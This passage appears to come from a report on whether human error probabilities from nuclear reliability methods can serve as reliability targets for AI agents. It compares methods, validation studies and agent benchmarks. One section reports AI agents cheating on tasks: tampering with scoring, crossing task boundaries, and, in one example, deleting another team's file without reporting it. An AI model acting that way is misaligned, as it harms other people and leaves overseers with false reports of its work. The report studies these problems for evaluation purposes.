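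IDHEAS-ECA analysts also add the effects of different factors, whereas SPAR-H analysts multiply the factors. Weights of 10, 2 and 5 multiply to 100, but starting from 1 and adding each weight's excess over 1 gives 1 + 9 + 1 + 4 = 15. A base HEP of 0.001 would therefore become 0.1 with multiplication and 0.015 with addition. The NRC had a team search the literature and interview developers of HRA methods to evaluate the basis for adding effects and for separating base values from modifiers.

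*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, is a large literature review that draws on nuclear operations and simulators, other industries, published experiments and expert judgment. It sorts the results into 27 tables, including one for the lowest error rates and one for situations in which a high percentage of people fail. According to Xing and colleagues, many older methods lack a strong basis in data, and the resulting uncertainties are sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. Their own approach still requires judgment, because someone has to decide which function and which factor a result from another industry belongs to.

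EMBRACE, from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, has a narrower source. Its values come from HuREX, a database of how operators perform in full-scope simulators of digital control rooms. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis*, explain that the analyst breaks an emergency procedure into "primitive tasks" of 22 types, each with its own error probability. These are seven of them:

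| Primitive task | Error probability |
|---|---|
| Directing someone to get information | 0.00006 |
| Reading a simple value | 0.00011 |
| Evaluating a trend | 0.00031 |
| Operating a simple control with separate positions | 0.0018 |
| Diagnosing | 0.0022 |
| Transferring to another procedure | 0.0056 |
| Operating a simple continuous control | 0.0153 |

In SPAR-H, a diagnosis is ten times as error-prone as an action. In EMBRACE, it is only slightly more error-prone than operating a switch, and about a seventh as error-prone as adjusting a continuous control. This is partly because "diagnosis" in SPAR-H can cover everything a crew does to understand an event, while in EMBRACE it is one small task among many in a procedure.

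The values for reading displays also differ. THERP gives 0.001 for misreading a digital display, about nine times EMBRACE's 0.00011. EMBRACE gives the same value for six kinds of checking and reading, including comparing values on a graph, which suggests that there were too few data to distinguish them. Kim and colleagues assign an error factor of 10 to any HEP below 0.001, so EMBRACE's estimate has a range of 0.000011 to 0.0011, which just includes THERP's value.

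To get the probability of a cognitive error, the analyst adds up the error probabilities of the primitive tasks. A procedure with ten simple readings, two transfers to other procedures, one instruction to operate a control and one simple operation would total about 0.016, with the two transfers contributing 70% of that. The analyst also weights the tasks for performance shaping factors (PSFs) such as stress and training, then multiplies the sum by the probability that the crew fails to correct its own errors.

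The other part of the EMBRACE total is the probability that the crew acts too late. If Ta is the time available, Tr the time required and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, then:

P(too late) = 1 − Φ[ln(Ta / Tr) / 0.3403]

A crew with exactly as much time as it typically needs will be too late in half of cases. The probability of being late falls to about 2% with twice as much time, and to one in a thousand with nearly three times as much. SPAR-H gives a much lower HEP when time is short, at 0.01 for an action when the time available only just equals the time required and nothing else is wrong. Even with stress and complexity included, the service-water crew's HEP is about 0.09 in SPAR-H, but it would be at least 0.5 in EMBRACE if the required time were the same.

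### Lower limits on the figures

Favorable conditions can make an HEP implausibly small. In SPAR-H, an action with a great deal of spare time, highly trained staff, good displays and good work processes would have an HEP of 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about one in 800,000. Whaley and colleagues suggest that no single HEP should be below 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

They argue that at such low error probabilities, failures too unlikely to include in the analysis start to matter. They put a man in his forties' chance of dying of a heart attack at about one in a million per hour. (That is almost 1% a year, which seems high, but the argument would also work with a lower rate.) This risk is negligible beside an HEP of one in a hundred but not beside an HEP of one in a million, and heart attacks are only one of countless unlikely ways to fail. An AI system can likewise fail because of a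 server or network connection, and a test that only scores the system's answers might not include such failures.

Operators can make mistakes even when they have plenty of time. Those at Three Mile Island had many hours and still made them, so the analyst has to consider how likely a crew is to make an error it can't undo. Whaley and colleagues say the evidence supports HEPs around one in a million only for highly repetitive, highly skilled work, such as taking weapons apart. They expect most HEPs for actions after an accident has begun to be between 0.1 and 0.0001.

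Analysts also set a minimum for the joint HEP, which is the probability that several human failure events all happen in one accident sequence. Three independent events, each with an HEP of 0.001, would have a joint HEP of one in a billion. The NRC's 2005 guide to good practice recommends a minimum of 0.00001, which is 10,000 times higher. Whaley and colleagues learned from the people who wrote the guide that the main purpose of this minimum was to make analysts think about dependence between events. An analyst with good evidence that the events are nearly independent may go lower.

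In EMBRACE, the analyst estimates this dependence with a formula. If the same crew handles two events and the same alarm prompts both responses, the formula can add 0.5 to the second HEP for the shared alarm, which is close to THERP's high dependence. It adds nothing for the alarm if a different crew handles the second event.

The minimums are much higher in the screening stage, when analysts use rough values to find the events that deserve detailed study. Kelly and Boring give 0.1 for a single event and 0.05 for a joint one, both deliberate overestimates. A developer who found an HEP of 0.1 in a plant's risk assessment would need to know whether it was a screening value. If it was, an AI system could match it and still make far more errors than the operators do.

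### Choosing a target

Suppose a developer wants an AI system to diagnose why a plant has lost its service water. Several figures could plausibly serve as the human benchmark. The last column below is the number of independent, error-free trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the system had met the target.

| Basis of the target | Target | Error-free trials |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H diagnosis, with the most credit for spare time | 0.0001 | about 30,000 |
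| SPAR-H action, ordinary conditions | 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| EMBRACE diagnosing task, before adjustments | 0.0022 | about 1,400 |
| SPAR-H diagnosis, ordinary conditions | 0.01 | 299 |
| SPAR-H diagnosis, short of time, high stress, high complexity | 0.50 | 5 |

The highest target is 5,000 times the lowest, although both come from the same method and concern the same kind of task. A developer who could choose the conditions after seeing the test results could make almost any system pass. A requirement that a system be "as reliable as the operator" is therefore usable only if it specifies the task, conditions and method in advance.

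Whoever sets the target also has to decide whether human weaknesses should make it easier. If time pressure, stress and complexity together raise an operator's probability of misdiagnosis 50-fold, to 0.50, but hardly affect the AI system, the AI could meet a target of 0.50 very easily. The operator's figure for ordinary conditions would be a stricter target, but it would not reflect how the person the AI would replace performs in that emergency.

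Choosing a method is no easier. The NRC's commissioners once directed its advisory committee on reactor safety to help find a single HRA model for the agency, or guidance on when to use each model. The NRC describes IDHEAS-ECA as partly a response to that request. A company looking for a human benchmark would also have to decide which model or models to use, with less experience of them than the NRC has.

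The familiar HEP of one in a thousand fits a system that operates switches on instruction, but it is the wrong figure for much of the work that developers have in mind for AI. Systems that interpret alarms or recommend a course of action are doing what SPAR-H calls diagnosis, for which the nominal HEP is ten times higher and the evidence is weaker. In *INTENT*, Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) proposed a method for estimating the probabilities of decision errors from existing data. They reported that analysts had no such method at the time and that risk assessments did not ordinarily include these errors, which were hard to anticipate.

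ATHEANA, another NRC method, assumes that highly trained staff with detailed procedures seldom fail at random, but fail when an unusual situation arises for which their training and procedures are inadequate. Analysts search for these situations, and a panel of experts estimates how likely the crew is to fail in each. Kelly and Boring warn that experts often disagree, and that even experts who agree may give different numbers because they use the scale differently. If ATHEANA's assumption is right, the error rate for diagnosis depends mostly on how often these situations occur, and a test of ordinary faults would show little about how an AI system compares with a crew.

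## How well the predicted figures match what operators do

The first premise of the argument for the human benchmark is that trained operators err on the task as often as the HRA figure predicts. Researchers have tested this by checking whether analysts agree and by comparing their estimates with observed error rates. Agreement is easier to test, but analysts who agree can all be wrong. If they disagree widely, most of them must be wrong, and a developer's target would depend on which analyst the plant hired.

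The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) was written to address two frequent criticisms. One is that practitioners are inconsistent, and the other is that HRA methods start from different assumptions and can therefore give different results.

### Agreement between analysts

The first large test took place in the 1980s at a European Commission research center in Ispra, Italy. Poucet (1988), in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*, reports that fifteen teams from eleven countries studied two jobs at a German nuclear plant. Both jobs involved the system that feeds water to the steam generators, where heat from the reactor boils it. One was a routine test with written procedures. The other was the response to a loss of outside power, in which the crew had 40 minutes before the water fell to a critical level.

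*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reports that the organizers had to narrow the routine job twice to get comparable results. At first each team used its own method, and the teams divided the job too differently for anyone to compare their answers. The organizers then specified two failures, one of which was leaving venting valves open after the test, and told everyone to use THERP and SLIM, a method in which judges rate the working conditions and the analyst converts the ratings into HEPs. The estimates still varied widely. Finally, the organizers specified a single failure and did all the modeling themselves, so the teams only had to work out the HEP. The spread narrowed but remained considerable. Teams using THERP sometimes chose different tables, and often chose different entries from the same table.

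In many cases the HEPs differed by several orders of magnitude even when the modeling was the same. Analysts using THERP agreed with each other most closely. THERP and SLIM gave similar results, partly because some teams had used THERP values to calibrate SLIM. The teams that divided the job most finely tended to overlook its most important errors.

The organizers compared only single values, which may exaggerate the disagreement. If one team's median is 0.001 and another's is 0.01, and both have an error factor of 10, their ranges overlap from 0.001 to 0.01.

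A later study, *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014), found better agreement. It compared nine teams' predictions of how crews at a US plant would handle simulated emergencies. Four methods were each used by two teams, and the ninth team used a mixture. The teams could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the training staff. For most actions, predictions from teams using the same method were within about a factor of ten of each other, though SPAR-H gave less consistent results than the other three. Some analysts had taken part in an earlier international study and may have learned from it.

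The easiest action in the American study was responding to a steam generator tube rupture (a leak of reactor cooling water into the steam side of the plant) with no further complications. Every team rated it easiest, but their HEPs varied a lot, and a couple were far below the rest. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that HRA has no consensus on the baseline HEP for generally good conditions. A developer would need that baseline to set a target for routine work.

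Much of the disagreement between analysts using the same method came from decisions the method left to them: which procedure steps to include when estimating how long a response takes, how to rate each performance shaping factor, and whether to give credit for recovery. Studying a scenario more thoroughly usually improved their understanding of it, but not necessarily their HEPs.

Supervision can bring analysts' estimates closer together. Gore, Dukelow and colleagues tested ASEP, a simplified form of THERP, in *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (1995). In a pilot, two examiners of reactor operators independently estimated HEPs for five tasks, and their estimates differed by between 10% and a factor of four. After one HRA specialist reviewed and adjusted both sets, the differences were between 8% and 40%. Some of that agreement comes from the same person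 having adjusted both sets.

### Estimates compared with recorded errors

The teams at Ispra had no observed error rates to compare with their estimates. Kirwan later made such a comparison, which Boring and colleagues describe in detail. Kirwan took 30 error scenarios from a database of human performance, nearly all with error rates observed in operating plants or simulators. Thirty experienced analysts estimated the HEPs from written descriptions within two days. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, another method common in the British nuclear industry.

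For 23 of the 30 analysts, the estimates correlated significantly with the true values. On average, 72% of an analyst's estimates were within a factor of 10 of the true value, and no analyst had fewer than 60% in that range. If an average analyst estimates a human error probability of 0.001, the true rate is probably between 0.0001 and 0.01, but there is more than a one in four chance that it is outside that range.

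Accuracy within a factor of 10 is loose for a reliability target. If the errors in the estimates followed a lognormal distribution with no overall bias, having 72% of estimates within a factor of 10 would imply that only about 39% were within a factor of 3. An AI system whose error rate exactly matched a typical estimate would then have about a 30% chance of erring more than three times as often as the operators.

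The analysts also judged their own accuracy poorly. Their perceived and actual accuracy overlapped by only 23%, and they were overconfident about as often as underconfident. The scenarios somewhat favored the methods, because they covered practised and rule-following work, mainly maintenance, and left out the diagnosis that crews must do in an accident.

Two smaller studies had similar results. In one, Zimolong had 48 people run a simulated factory under twelve sets of conditions and counted each failure to stop a machine in time for maintenance as an error. The overall error rate was 0.029, compared with predictions of 0.037 from SLIM and 0.016 or 0.024 from THERP, depending on the multiplier. But the judges' ranking of the twelve conditions by difficulty had a correlation of only 0.38 with the actual ranking. The judges were not HRA experts, and some of the "errors" may have been deliberate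 gambles, because participants had an incentive to finish more parts before stopping the machine.

Maguire used HEART to estimate aircrew error rates, and the estimates were within a factor of ten of rates from US Army records. The comparison depended on an adjustment for errors that caused no incident and so usually went unreported.

### Predictions for crews in a simulator

The international study that preceded the American one put fourteen licensed crews through emergencies in a full-scope simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Thirteen HRA teams predicted how the crews would do. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) reports that, to guard against bias, the crews weren't told the scenarios in advance and the staff who analyzed their performance hadn't seen the predictions.

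The scenarios contained fifteen human failure events, nine following a tube rupture and six following a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. Each emergency had an ordinary version and a more complex one. In the ordinary tube rupture, all fourteen crews identified and isolated the damaged steam generator in time. In the complex version, the radiation readings that normally help crews find the leak had failed, and seven of the fourteen did not identify and isolate the generator in time.

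The teams' HEPs for the same event varied greatly between methods, although the organizers had defined each event strictly. Many teams also ranked the events wrongly, especially the events following the tube rupture. In some analyses, the HEPs for very easy and very hard events differed by less than a factor of ten.

For the hardest events, several teams gave HEPs that were too low. Some considered only the crew's initial diagnosis and assumed that the written procedures would be enough after that. But crews have to keep interpreting the situation while following a procedure. In the complex loss-of-water scenario, for example, crews were so absorbed in restoring the supply that they didn't question faulty level readings. Other teams described the difficulties correctly but didn't raise the HEP to reflect them.

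The HRA teams were too pessimistic about what crews do after a failure. In the loss-of-water scenarios, crews were supposed to start an alternative way of cooling the reactor before the steam generators ran dry. Every crew that missed this deadline still started the cooling before the core was damaged. Most teams had used THERP's dependence formulas and predicted a higher chance of a second failure. Yang and Park's student data, however, pointed towards more dependence than THERP's moderate level. One reason for the difference may be that the Halden crews kept getting new information, which gave them another chance to notice what was wrong.

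In the American study, most methods ranked the actions in roughly the right order. But many teams again underestimated the difficulty of the hardest action, which all four crews failed. That action was the response to a loss of cooling and seal water for the reactor's pumps.

### A test with 4,071 exam tasks

Fourteen crews are too few to measure a low error rate. Gore and colleagues had a much larger sample from the simulator exams that US operators must pass to keep their licenses. Between February 1991 and December 1992, examiners graded individual operators on 4,071 tasks important to safety, and the operators failed 45, or 1.1%. Each task involved several steps, so this figure is compatible with an HEP of one in a thousand for a single step.

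Four examiners and an HRA specialist used ASEP to estimate HEPs for a random sample of 162 tasks. From these, Gore and colleagues calculated that about 89 of the 4,071 tasks should have ended in failure, almost exactly twice the actual number. Allowing for sampling error, ASEP was too high by a factor of between about 1.2 and 4. They then divided the tasks by predicted HEP:

| Range of predicted HEPs | Average prediction | Estimated number of tasks | Failures | Observed failure rate | Prediction divided by observation |
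|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.0219 | 0.011 | 2,789 | 25 | 0.0090 | 1.19 |
| 0.0220 to 0.0423 | 0.032 | 854 | 16 | 0.0187 | 1.70 |
| 0.0492 to 0.1880 | 0.076 | 427 | 4 | 0.0094 | 8.11 |

ASEP's predictions were about right for the tasks it rated easy and far too high for those it rated hard. Operators failed the tasks rated hardest about as rarely as those rated easiest. Four failures are a small number, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between four and the 32 that ASEP implied. The predictions still had some value, since Gore and colleagues could reject, at about the 1% significance level, the hypothesis that the predictions were unrelated to the true failure rates.

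These results are for individuals, whereas a plant's risk model usually needs the failure probability of a whole crew. If a colleague corrected an operator's mistake during the exam, the operator still failed the task. The examiners' reports also contained little information about the layout of each control room, so the analysts had to fill in details from experience.

ASEP overestimated failures in these exams, while several teams at Halden underestimated them for the hardest events. A single correction factor for HRA would therefore make some of its figures less accurate.

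### Why one in a thousand is hard to check

None of these studies has nearly enough trials to check an HEP of 0.001 for one particular action. Estimating such a rate to within a factor of two would require about eight errors, and therefore about 8,000 trials. Fourteen crews would each have to repeat the same scenario more than 570 times, and they would soon memorize it.

For both simulator studies, the researchers used a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a distribution that gives little weight to any prior opinion about the failure rate and updates it with the crews' results. The same calculation gives the ranges in this table:

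| Action | Crews that failed | Range for the true failure rate (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Halden: isolating the damaged steam generator, ordinary version | 0 of 14 | 0.0001 to 0.13 |
| Halden: the same action with failed radiation readings | 7 of 14 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| US: responding to an uncomplicated tube rupture | 0 of 3 | 0.0006 to 0.44 |
| US: responding to the loss of cooling and seal water for the pumps | 4 of 4 | 0.64 to 0.9995 |

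The results can show that an HEP of 0.05 is too low for a hard action. For an easy action, they are compatible with an HEP of either 0.001 or 0.1. The evidence about HRA's accuracy is therefore stronger for high error rates than for the low rates that make HEPs attractive as AI targets.

Experimenters can produce more errors by making a scenario harder, as they did at Halden, but Boring and colleagues warn that it may then be unclear how much the errors matter in the real world. The resulting error rate applies to a situation designed to cause errors, so a risk analyst would also need to know how often such situations arise.

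Operating records contain few serious accidents. Event reports describe what went wrong but usually not how often operators prevented trouble by responding correctly, so they usually don't show how many opportunities for error there were.

Simulator crews also know that someone is watching them. During an exam they expect something to go wrong, while a crew on a quiet shift may be complacent until the alarms sound. Exams also cause stress, though arguably less than a real accident. Gore and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how large these effects are, so even a perfect count of simulator errors would leave some doubt about the error rate in a working plant.

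### Whether errors have a rate at all

Some critics object to the idea of an HEP, not only to the estimates. Erik Hollnagel, the psychologist who developed the HRA method CREAM, and others hold that errors come from situations, that "human error" is not a property of a person, and that nobody can give it a rate as they might for a pump. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, call the term biased and say that it tends to hide how systems fail. They note that the US road safety agency attributed 94% of crashes to driver error, and that others have turned this into a claim that human error causes 94% of serious accidents.

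The Halden results largely support the critics. The same crews had to do the same thing in both tube ruptures, and failures rose from none to seven because some instruments had stopped working. Suppose that crews fail to isolate the steam generator once in 1,000 ordinary ruptures but half the time when the radiation readings are missing. If the readings are missing in one rupture out of 100, the overall failure rate is about 0.006, and over 80% of it comes from the faulty instruments. If they are missing in one out of 1,000, the overall rate is 0.0015, so the "operator error rate" is four times lower even though the operators are no different.

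But seven crews succeeded without the readings. The NRC found large differences in how crews handled the same scenario, and concluded that these differences affected whether they succeeded. If the situation doesn't fully determine the outcome, it makes sense to speak of the probability of failure in that situation. HRA analysts already adjust for conditions, and Cooper, Lois and colleagues write that since the early 1970s the field has been getting better at accounting for the circumstances that lead people to take unsafe actions. The objection is therefore stronger against a figure of one in a thousand quoted by itself than against an HEP for a well-described situation.

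Defenders of HRA also reply, on practical grounds, that HEPs rank risks well enough for a plant model. In *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events*, Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) think estimating one HEP for each failure event in the model works well in practice, because skilled analysts can give a realistic value for the tasks that event covers. They also say that human analysts vary so much that their estimates may not be the best standard for an accurate HEP.

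The evidence on ranking is mixed. Most of Kirwan's analysts and most methods in the American study did reasonably well, while many teams at Halden did not. In the ASEP exam results, predicted difficulty was somewhat related to actual difficulty, but the tasks with the highest predictions were not those operators failed most. An engineer using HEPs to choose which control panel to improve first will probably do better than by guessing, but will sometimes choose the wrong one. The human benchmark depends on the size of each HEP, so even a perfect ranking would not be enough for it.

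### When a cautious estimate makes a lax target

Analysts often set HEPs high on purpose. Swain, who wrote the ASEP procedure, called it "somewhat conservative" because its users can't consider every possible source of error. In the American study, some analysts gave no credit for recovery only because they preferred a conservative result. Liao and colleagues don't necessarily see this as a problem, as long as analysts explain their reasons and can return to the estimate if it proves important.

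An HEP that is too high makes a plant's risk model overstate the plant's risk. The owner may then add an unnecessary alarm or second checker, which costs money but usually doesn't make the plant less safe. If the same HEP becomes the target for an AI system that replaces the operator, the AI can meet the target while making more errors than the operator did.

In the exam data, an AI system that matched ASEP's predictions would have failed about 89 tasks, while the operators failed 45. On the tasks that ASEP rated hardest, it would have failed about 32, while the operators failed four. A regulator who approved the system because it was "as reliable as the predicted operator" would have accepted about eight times as many failures on those tasks as the actual operators had.

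For some hard actions the problem is reversed. If analysts had given an HEP of 0.1 for the action that all four American crews failed, an AI system that failed it 30% of the time would have missed the target by a factor of three but very probably still have done better than the crews.

A developer can't solve this by choosing a method with a known bias. The NRC found that no method at Halden gave consistently high or low HEPs, and it cautioned regulators against assuming that a particular method is inherently conservative. Gore and colleagues tried to correct ASEP by fitting a curve to predicted and observed failure rates, but 45 failures were too few to give a useful correction.

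A better target would come from measuring operators directly. The average failure rate for individual operators in the exams was 1.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.5%. That interval is far narrower than the uncertainty in a typical predicted HEP. An AI system could take the same kinds of exam tasks under the same grading rules, and the comparison would not depend on the table being right about operators. It would cover only those tasks, however, and collecting 45 failures took nearly two years of licensing exams.

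## Whether an AI error rate and a human error probability count the same thing

Even if a plant knew exactly how often its operators err, it could compare an AI system with them only if both error rates counted the same thing. Premise 2 of the argument for the human benchmark is that they do. For this to be true, the task boundaries, the method of counting opportunities for error, the definition of an error and the working conditions must all match. Benchmarks for AI agents (language models that act through software) usually measure the share of whole tasks that an agent completes, which is not the same quantity as a nominal HEP.

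### One procedure, several error rates

Suppose that an AI agent works through a 20-step procedure and gets each step wrong with a probability of 0.001. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a run is:

1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 0.02

A benchmark that requires every step to be right would give this agent a score of about 98%. The 2% failure rate looks 20 times too high next to an HEP of one in a thousand, even though the agent makes one error per thousand steps. To fail only one procedure in a thousand, the agent would need an error rate of about 0.00005 per step.

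The operator's error probability also grows with the number of steps. THERP's nominal HEP for omitting a step from a long procedure with check-off is 0.003, which gives about a 5.8% chance of omitting at least one step in 20, before any recovery. An agent that makes an error of any kind in 2% of such 20-step procedures would err about a third as often as THERP predicts operators will omit a step.

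Converting between an error rate per step and an error rate per procedure is safe only if the errors are independent. In a 20-step procedure with an error rate of 0.001 per step, the rate per procedure is 0.001 if a single misreading at the start spoils every step, and 0.02 if no run ever contains two errors. A developer who knows only the per-procedure rate from a benchmark can therefore work out the per-step rate only to within a factor of 20.

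Recovery widens the range further. Suppose that the agent runs the procedure 1,000 times and attempts 20 wrong actions, each in a different run. Screening software blocks five of them. The other 15 reach the plant, where the agent notices and corrects 12 in time. The log then supports all of these error rates:

| Errors counted | Opportunities counted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong actions attempted | 20,000 steps | 0.001 |
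| 20 runs with a wrong action attempted | 1,000 runs | 0.02 |
| 15 runs in which a wrong action reached the plant | 1,000 runs | 0.015 |
| 3 runs with an uncorrected error | 1,000 runs | 0.003 |
| 3 uncorrected errors | 20,000 steps | 0.00015 |

The highest rate is 133 times the lowest, though each could be reported honestly. The 0.001 rate is the one to compare with a nominal HEP from THERP's tables. The 0.003 rate is closer in kind to the probability of a human failure event in a plant's risk model.

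### What counts as one action

A "step" can also vary in size. Park, McComb and colleagues (2026), in *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures*, describe a prototype in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chooses actions in a nuclear plant simulator during an abnormal event. In their slides, Park and colleagues divide the work into actions such as starting a component, adjusting a valve or choosing a branch of the procedure, because they consider mouse clicks too fine a unit and whole procedure steps too coarse. These actions are about the size of THERP's tasks.

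Their list of actions also includes advancing to the next step. If an agent's log records one advance for every control action, a 20-step procedure has 40 opportunities for error instead of 20. The same 20 errors in 1,000 runs would then give a rate of 0.0005, half the earlier figure, even though the agent did nothing differently.

Some HEPs cover much less than a task. In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri analyze the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX. They divide the checklist that the pilots needed into five tasks and list the ways a crew could fail at each. One task is holding the control column. The probability of operating it incorrectly is 0.00029, rising to 0.0008 with high stress and degraded attention. An AI system with an error rate of 0.0008 would match the pilots' estimated rate for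 only one way of failing at one of the five tasks.

Jafarli and Al-Douri add that analysts still have to define the failure modes of AI systems before they can quantify the probability of AI errors. A list of human failure modes won't be enough. Park and colleagues checked their software with faulty commands, including one that set a valve to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator with a dial that stops at 1 can't make that error, so no HEP covers it.

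The crash also shows that the number of opportunities for human error can depend on the machine. The pilots needed the checklist because flight software, relying on a single faulty sensor, kept pushing the nose down. An AI system in a control room could create work that operators don't have now, such as noticing that the AI has gone wrong and taking over. Comparing the AI's error rate with the operator's old HEP would leave out any errors operators make in this new work.

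If an AI only gives advice, its errors are wrong recommendations, not actions, and they do harm only if the operator follows them. *NuHF-Claw* proposes an agent of this kind, a co-pilot, on the grounds that unconstrained authority to act would violate defense in depth, the nuclear industry's principle of having several layers of protection. The relevant comparison is then between an operator with the agent and an operator without it, and the agent's own error rate isn't enough to make that comparison.

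### Attempted errors and completed errors

The main output of Park and colleagues' prototype is a log of every action the agent proposes. Each entry records the procedure step, the action, whether the software accepted it, the reason for any rejection, and the state of the simulated plant before the action. For accepted actions, it also records the state afterwards. Rejected actions never reach the simulator but stay in the log, so analysts could calculate error rates with and without the software's screening.

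However, counting rejected actions can miss errors. The software checks that an action has the right form, that its value is within the permitted range and that the simulator can carry it out. It doesn't yet fully check whether the action suits the purpose of the current step. If the procedure called for a valve to be half open and the agent opened it completely, the software could accept the action. Someone who knows the procedure would also have to grade the accepted actions.

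Developers could reasonably argue that the error rate after screening is the fair one, since the agent would never run without its screening software. Operators can have such software too. Park and colleagues cite an earlier system that checks an operator's intended action against the procedure and intervenes if the action seems inappropriate. If the plant would install screening for the AI, the human figure should include credit for similar screening. Otherwise, the comparison is partly between a plant with the software and a plant without it.

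Guidance from other industries also separates these quantities. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that test reports give separate figures for prohibited actions that an agent attempted, those that controls blocked, the frequency and severity of errors, and the success of recovery. It advises against combining these figures into one score and recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing begins. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise treats recoverability as a separate dimension for systems that act on the outside world.

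### Error rates in repeated runs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the fullest recent measurements in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and in the part they used, an agent changes airline bookings and issues refunds. Each model attempted every task five times. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026, so the newest are missing.

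If p is the share of the five runs in which an agent completes a task, its consistency on that task is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds all five times scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that fails all five times. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all the models, even though they turned off random sampling wherever a model's settings allowed it. Over 24 months of new releases, overall reliability improved only a little, and much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

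An operator's HEP describes one specified task, but a benchmark error rate is an average over many. Two agents can therefore have the same 10% error rate on a benchmark and fail in different ways. One might always fail the same tenth of the tasks, while the other has a 10% chance of failing any task on each run. Over five runs, the first completes 90% of the tasks every time, while the second completes only about 59% every time. The second agent's 10% works like an HEP because it applies to each task. The first agent's error rate is 0 on most tasks and 1 on the rest, so a plant that knew which tasks it fails could leave those to people.

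Showing an error rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 independent trials without an error. Repeating one task that many times would support the claim only for that task.

Neither benchmark is large enough for this. Even if an agent succeeded on all 825 GAIA runs, and the runs were independent, its true error rate could still be about 0.4%. For the airline tasks, with 130 runs, it could be 2.3%. Benchmarks also contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key. If the key is wrong for one task in 500, a perfect agent will appear to fail 0.2% of the time.

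The conditions that cause errors also differ between people and models. Rabanser and colleagues made a fifth of the tool calls fail, for example by timing out, and most models did almost as well as before. But rewording the instructions without changing their meaning had a large effect on some models. An operator's performance shaping factors include stress and fatigue, which don't affect a language model, and HRA tables have no multiplier for rewording a request, such as from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Testing an AI under an operator's normal conditions could therefore miss the conditions that matter most for the AI.

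### Cheating is not a slip

Some of the newest figures on AI agents measure cheating, which an HEP doesn't cover. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, the test gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8%, the highest, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

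Cheating here means tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

An operator who slips means to turn one switch and turns another. The agent in the example carried out the action it had selected, and the fault was in the selection. THERP's HEPs do not account for an operator who deliberately defeats the purpose of the job. Gray Swan's 0.8% does not measure how often the agent turns the wrong switch, so comparing it with an HEP of 0.1% does not show that the best AI agent is eight times less reliable than an operator.

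HRA covers some of the shortcuts people take. In Bell and Swain's generator test, however, operators who don't check off their steps properly raise the HEP only if they then skip a step. In Gray Swan's test, any run in which the agent cheats counts against the model. Under that rule, every operator who initialed a step without checking it might count as a failure, even if the generator was set correctly.

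The sample is also too small to measure rates near one in a thousand. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of its test five times, and that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If each model made 125 runs, five for each scenario, 0.8% is a single run. The real number of runs may be different, because some of the other rates don't match a whole number of runs out of 125. A model that never cheated in 125 independent runs could still have a true rate as high as 2.4%. If the five runs of a scenario always came out the same, the 125 runs would amount to only 25 trials, and the true rate could be as high as 11%.

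An AI system's measured success rate also depends on what counts as cheating. Excluding passes obtained by cheating lowered the average pass rate of 22 models on a cybersecurity test from 41.5% to 26.1% (Kouremetis, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*). UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses a language model to search the records for such behavior and treats the results as lower bounds because the search may miss some cases. A plant would need a separate limit for cheating, and human reliability analysis has no human figure on which to base one.

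### What a human baseline requires

Developers could avoid many of these problems by having operators and AI systems do the same tasks under the same rules. AI researchers call the human result a human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and how much time they had. It also asks developers to report any important differences between the human and AI tests or, if they have no human baseline, to explain why.

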